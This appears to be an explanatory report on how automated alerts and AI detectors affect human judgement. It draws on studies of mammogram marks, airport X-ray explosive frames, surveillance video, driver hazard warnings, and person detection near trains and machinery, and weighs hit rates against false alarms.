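A person who judges each alert adds little to this detector. The person finds seven of the ten events it misses but wrongly dismisses between four and five of its 90 true alerts. If the person cannot dismiss alerts, the remaining misses fall by more than half. Every false alarm then leads to an intervention, which is tolerable if the intervention is opening a suitcase but not if it is surgery.

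### Why rare events are easy to miss

Lowering an alert's threshold reduces misses but can produce many more false alarms. Suppose that a detector has a d′ of 3, which is better than most of the alerts described so far, and that 100 of 10,000 cases are events. Lowering its threshold to raise the hit rate from 90% to 99% would catch nine more events and increase false alarms from about 425 to 2,480, or about 228 extra false alarms for each extra event caught. Checking them all might be worthwhile if the event is a bomb, but only if people keep checking carefully.

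Relying on people to find the events instead is risky, because they often miss things they rarely see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before they report one.

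Experts have the same problem. When Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of trained readers, the readers missed 30% of the cancers. In most screening programs, fewer than 1% of images show cancer.

An alert might help partly because events are more common among the cases it flags. In the worked example, one case in 100 is an event, compared with one in nine flagged cases. If people searched flagged cases as thoroughly as they search any set with that share of events, Wolfe's figures suggest that they would miss about 16% of the events in them instead of 30%. However, only one in 236 unflagged cases is an event, so people might search those even less thoroughly than they would without an alert. Both predictions are extrapolations from experiments without alerts.

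### Marks on mammograms

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms was an early attempt to solve this problem. Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection* reports that it cost an estimated $400 million a year or more, but that large studies found little improvement in cancer detection. One reason may be that developers tested it on image sets in which cancer was common.

Those studies tested older software, so they are a poor guide to what current AI can do. Trials of newer systems can also be hard to interpret, because they often change more than the alert. In Sweden's MASAI trial, for example, AI marked suspicious areas and also determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's images. Comparing the trial's results with ordinary screening measures the combined effect of both changes.

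In her own experiments, Kunar isolated the question of when to show the marks. She taught students to recognize cancers and gave them 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. It also put a mark on 225 of the 900 healthy images, so only about one mark in five was on a cancer.

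In one condition of the first experiment, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, students answered first and could then choose to see any marks. In the second experiment, the alternative condition always showed the marks after the student's first answer, as confirmation.

| | Marks from the start | Marks after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, first experiment (seeing marks was optional) | 26% | 32% |
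| Cancers missed, second experiment (students always saw marks) | 29% | 21% |

Students who could choose looked at the marks in only 34% of cases, and were not significantly more likely to look when there was a cancer. Their false-alarm rate was lower than when students saw the marks from the start (17% compared with 30%), mainly because they saw fewer false marks. When students always saw the marks after answering, they missed fewer cancers without a significant change in false alarms.

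The 21% and 32% figures come from separate experiments. Kunar urged students in the second to take their time, because some in the first had answered too fast to have looked. That instruction probably explains little of the difference, because when the marks were shown from the start, students did no better in the second experiment than in the first.

In the second experiment, students missed 6% of the cancers that were correctly marked if the marks appeared from the start, and 11% if they appeared afterward. They missed far more cancers that lay outside the mark, and missed the most when there was no mark. Showing the marks afterward helped students find cancers outside the mark, but made no significant difference when there was no mark. More accurate software would misplace fewer marks, so the advantage of showing them afterward would probably shrink or disappear.

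Some of the detections outside the mark may have been lucky. Students only had to answer "cancer" or "no cancer", so a student who believed a misplaced mark got credit for a cancer they had never seen. Their second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, which suggests that they reacted to the mark without searching the image again. In a clinic, such a mistake could still save the patient if follow-up tests covered the whole breast, but a biopsy of the marked spot alone would miss the cancer.

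Neither experiment included students who never saw marks, so the results can't show whether any of these arrangements was better than no software. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people found more cancers with a correct mark than without software, but missed many more when the mark was wrong or absent.

People may also search less thoroughly on a first look without marks when they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of the image in this situation than when they had no software. She argues that her results still favor using marks as confirmation, and they do favor it over the two alternatives she tested. But they don't rule out that an unaided reader would have searched more carefully than any of the students.

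### A bomb alert that hides a knife

Airport screeners look for several kinds of threat at once, and an alert for one kind can affect how well they find the others. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and included 99 in the analysis. The screeners had 15 seconds to check each X-ray image for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around anything that might be a bomb.

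The 534 bags contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The detector correctly framed 48 of the bombs (75%) and put 32 frames in the wrong place, a false-alarm rate of 7%. These rates are realistic for equipment used at airports. For one group of screeners, all 32 wrong frames were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags that had a gun or a knife somewhere outside the frame. For a third group, half were on each kind of bag.

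Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups where some of the wrong frames appeared on bags with weapons. The effect for guns, which are easier to spot, was smaller and less consistent. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a frame may lead people to stop before searching the rest of the bag.

The loss may be greater than eight points for knives in wrongly framed bags. When all the wrong frames were on bags with weapons, only 16 of the 32 knives were in wrongly framed bags. If screeners found the other 16 as often as before, their detection rate for knives in the wrongly framed bags fell by about 16 points. The mixed group had only eight wrongly framed bags with knives but did no better at finding knives, so either the effect on each bag was larger or the frames disrupted the screeners' search more generally.

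Unlike Kunar's students, the screeners had to click on the threat, so they got no credit for rejecting a bag because of a misplaced frame. This makes the losses more convincing. Students in an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues missed most of the knives in images with a misplaced cue, so training may offer some protection.

The screeners found 90% to 93% of bombs, whichever kind of wrong frame they saw. Even if they accepted all 48 correct frames, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the detector missed, so they were clearly still searching for bombs themselves. But every group had the detector, so the experiment can't show how many extra bombs it helped them find, or whether finding those bombs was worth the missed knives.

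Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners continue to inspect every image and send every bag with an alarm to a second search, in which staff test it for traces of explosives or open it. This arrangement did best in the calculation above. It would also reduce the harm from misplaced frames, because someone who opens a bag to look for a bomb may find the knife. It requires a second search of about 7% of the bags that contain no explosives, or fewer with newer scanners.

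In the experiment, 24% of the bags held a threat. Real bombs are far rarer at airports, and even with the fake threats that airports add to the images during normal work, only about 2% to 4% of bags show a threat. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm when threats are this rare.

### Learning to ignore false marks on video

An alert that catches every event would let people ignore everything it does not mark, but it usually raises many false alarms. In *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos*, Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues (2015) compared such an alert with one that caught 70% of events and raised fewer false alarms, and with no alert. The same people watched under all three conditions, in three sessions on different days.

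Participants were more likely to respond to an event when an alert marked it. In the first session with alerts, however, they raised almost twice as many false alarms as they did without alerts, because they reacted to the computer's false marks before looking properly. Their false alarm rate fell sharply in later sessions as they learned to discount false marks.

After practice, people had the highest precision (the share of their responses that were correct) with the alert that caught every event. A test with only one session would have made this alert look much worse. But precision doesn't count misses. Someone who responded to one event and ignored the rest would have perfect precision, so this measure alone can't identify the best alert for a task in which misses have serious consequences.

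The experiment also gave one alert a hit rate that real surveillance software can't guarantee, so people who learned to rely on its silence could miss targets in practice.

### Warnings to drivers

A driver has little time to check whether a warning is true. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short clips of real traffic and asked them to react as quickly as possible to anything that required an immediate response, such as a car pulling out. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard and drivers indicated whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps warned of the hazard in 80% of clips.

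When the beeps came half a second before the hazard began to develop, drivers responded about 0.4 seconds sooner than in a separate set of clips without beeps. At 100 km/h, a car travels 11 meters in that time. Even beeps that came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared sped up responses. The earliest beeps lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, but drivers still chose the correct side more than 90% of the time.

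In the clips where the alert missed the hazard, drivers were not significantly slower than without an alert. This is the favorable case in the equation for an alert's benefit, where the person gains when the alert sounds and loses nothing when it is silent. However, the drivers had good reason to stay watchful because they knew that every clip contained a hazard.

In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and the beeps could be false alarms. The presence or absence of beeps was correct in 80% of clips for one group of drivers and in 50%, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. A statistical comparison favored "no effect" over "some effect" by more than ten to one.

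Drivers in the 50% group were right to ignore the beeps. Those in the 80% group could have gained speed but little accuracy. Drivers in the experiment were correct about 93% of the time, and Meyer and Kuchar's formula implies that perfect use of an alert that is right 80% of the time would raise this only to about 94%. The same alert might help more at night or when a driver is distracted.

Song and Wolfe suspect that the false alarms caused drivers to ignore the warnings, but the experiments also differed in how many clips contained a hazard. Drivers could treat a beep as a signal to respond when every clip contained one, but when half the clips did not, they first had to decide whether there was anything to respond to. An experiment that changed only the number of false alarms could distinguish between these explanations.

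A single false alarm can matter if it is the first alert a driver receives. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 people drove on a simulated highway, where spoken or written alerts told them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Each driver received three alerts, and either the first or the second was false. The table shows how long drivers held up the emergency vehicle after the true alerts.

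| Order of alerts | Delay after the first true alert | Delay after the second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| False, true, true | 8.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Drivers whose first alert was false caused about seven seconds more delay at their first true alert than drivers whose first alert was true. After the second true alert, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Boredom is an unlikely explanation. The drivers who had a false alert first did get their first true alert eight minutes later in a monotonous drive, but they did better after another eight minutes.

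One true alert seems to have undone most of the effect of an early false alarm. On real roads, drivers might wait months for a true alert, so the false alarm could affect them for much longer. All the drivers in the simulation received alerts, so the results don't show how much delay there would have been without them. Unlike the losses in the explosives factory, the delays caused by each driver add up, so an ambulance arrives earlier if half the drivers on its route move aside sooner, even if the other half ignore the alert.

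### People near trains and machinery

A detector's hit rate counts every miss equally, but overlooking someone on a railway track is much worse than overlooking someone on a distant platform. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) examined whether people consider this difference when they judge an AI system. In three experiments, each with 33 participants, people watched sequences of ten images from beside or in front of a train. Red highlights showed whom a simulated AI had detected, and participants rated its performance from 0 to 100.

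| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95 |
| Highlighted an object as well as all the people | 79 |
| Missed people who were relatively hard to see | 66 |
| Missed people who were easy to see | 54 |
| Missed a hard-to-see person on the track just ahead | 36 |
| Missed a hard-to-see person far away and off the track | 82 |

Participants in Müller's study rated misses as worse than false alarms mainly when the missed person was close to the train. The missed person's position affected ratings more than anything else Müller varied, although the instructions said that the AI was only meant to detect people and could not judge danger.

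Müller warns that auditors who judge this way may be assessing more than the AI's assigned task. But someone deciding whether to use an alert needs to know how much harm its misses could cause. Two detectors with the same hit rate can have very different values if only one of them tends to miss people on the track. It would help to report hit rates separately for people in danger and people at a safe distance.

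When the AI missed people who were easy to see, participants also rated the sequence as a whole lower (54) than the individual images (69 on average). They seem to have felt that a few bad moments can outweigh many good ones. However, Müller measured opinions about an AI, not whether its highlights would help a train driver notice anyone.

A detector that misses a person in some images can still give a timely warning. *Toolbox Spotter* (Eiffert, Wendel and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system for construction sites and factories that warns workers and machine operators when someone is in a danger area. The authors work for Presien, which developed the system. They tested three settings on 34 recorded clips of about 20 seconds each. The middle two columns of the table count individual video frames, and the last counts people who triggered at least one alert while in view.

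| Setting | Detections that were correct | Appearances of people detected | People who triggered an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest false alarms | 90% | 73% | 97% |
| Default | 84% | 82% | 100% |
| Fastest response | 75% | 91% | 100% |

With the default setting, the system missed people in about 18% of their appearances but eventually raised an alert for all of them. An alert can still come too late. The most common delay was about 0.2 seconds with the default setting and one second with the setting that minimized false alarms. A vehicle moving at 10 km/h travels about two meters in the additional 0.8 seconds or so.

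Users can also draw a zone in the camera's view and receive alerts only about people inside it. This removes false alarms about people in safe places without raising the alert threshold for people in danger, which suits the priorities of Müller's participants. The method works only if the user draws the zone correctly and the camera has a full view of it.

How an alert reaches workers also matters. In early trials on building sites, workers found lights and sounds too distracting or too easy to overlook, and some misused the system or stopped using it. The company therefore chose a vibrating wristband as the main signal. The later test used only recordings, so it did not measure whether workers noticed the vibration or moved away in time.

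A score of 100% on 34 clips is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each clip contained one person, a system that misses 8% of people would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. The same system would have less than a one in five chance of detecting all of the next 20 people. Eiffert and colleagues also used a separate test for the clips in which a person was hardest to see, and performance on it was significantly lower. A test would need about 300 people and no misses to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in a hundred.
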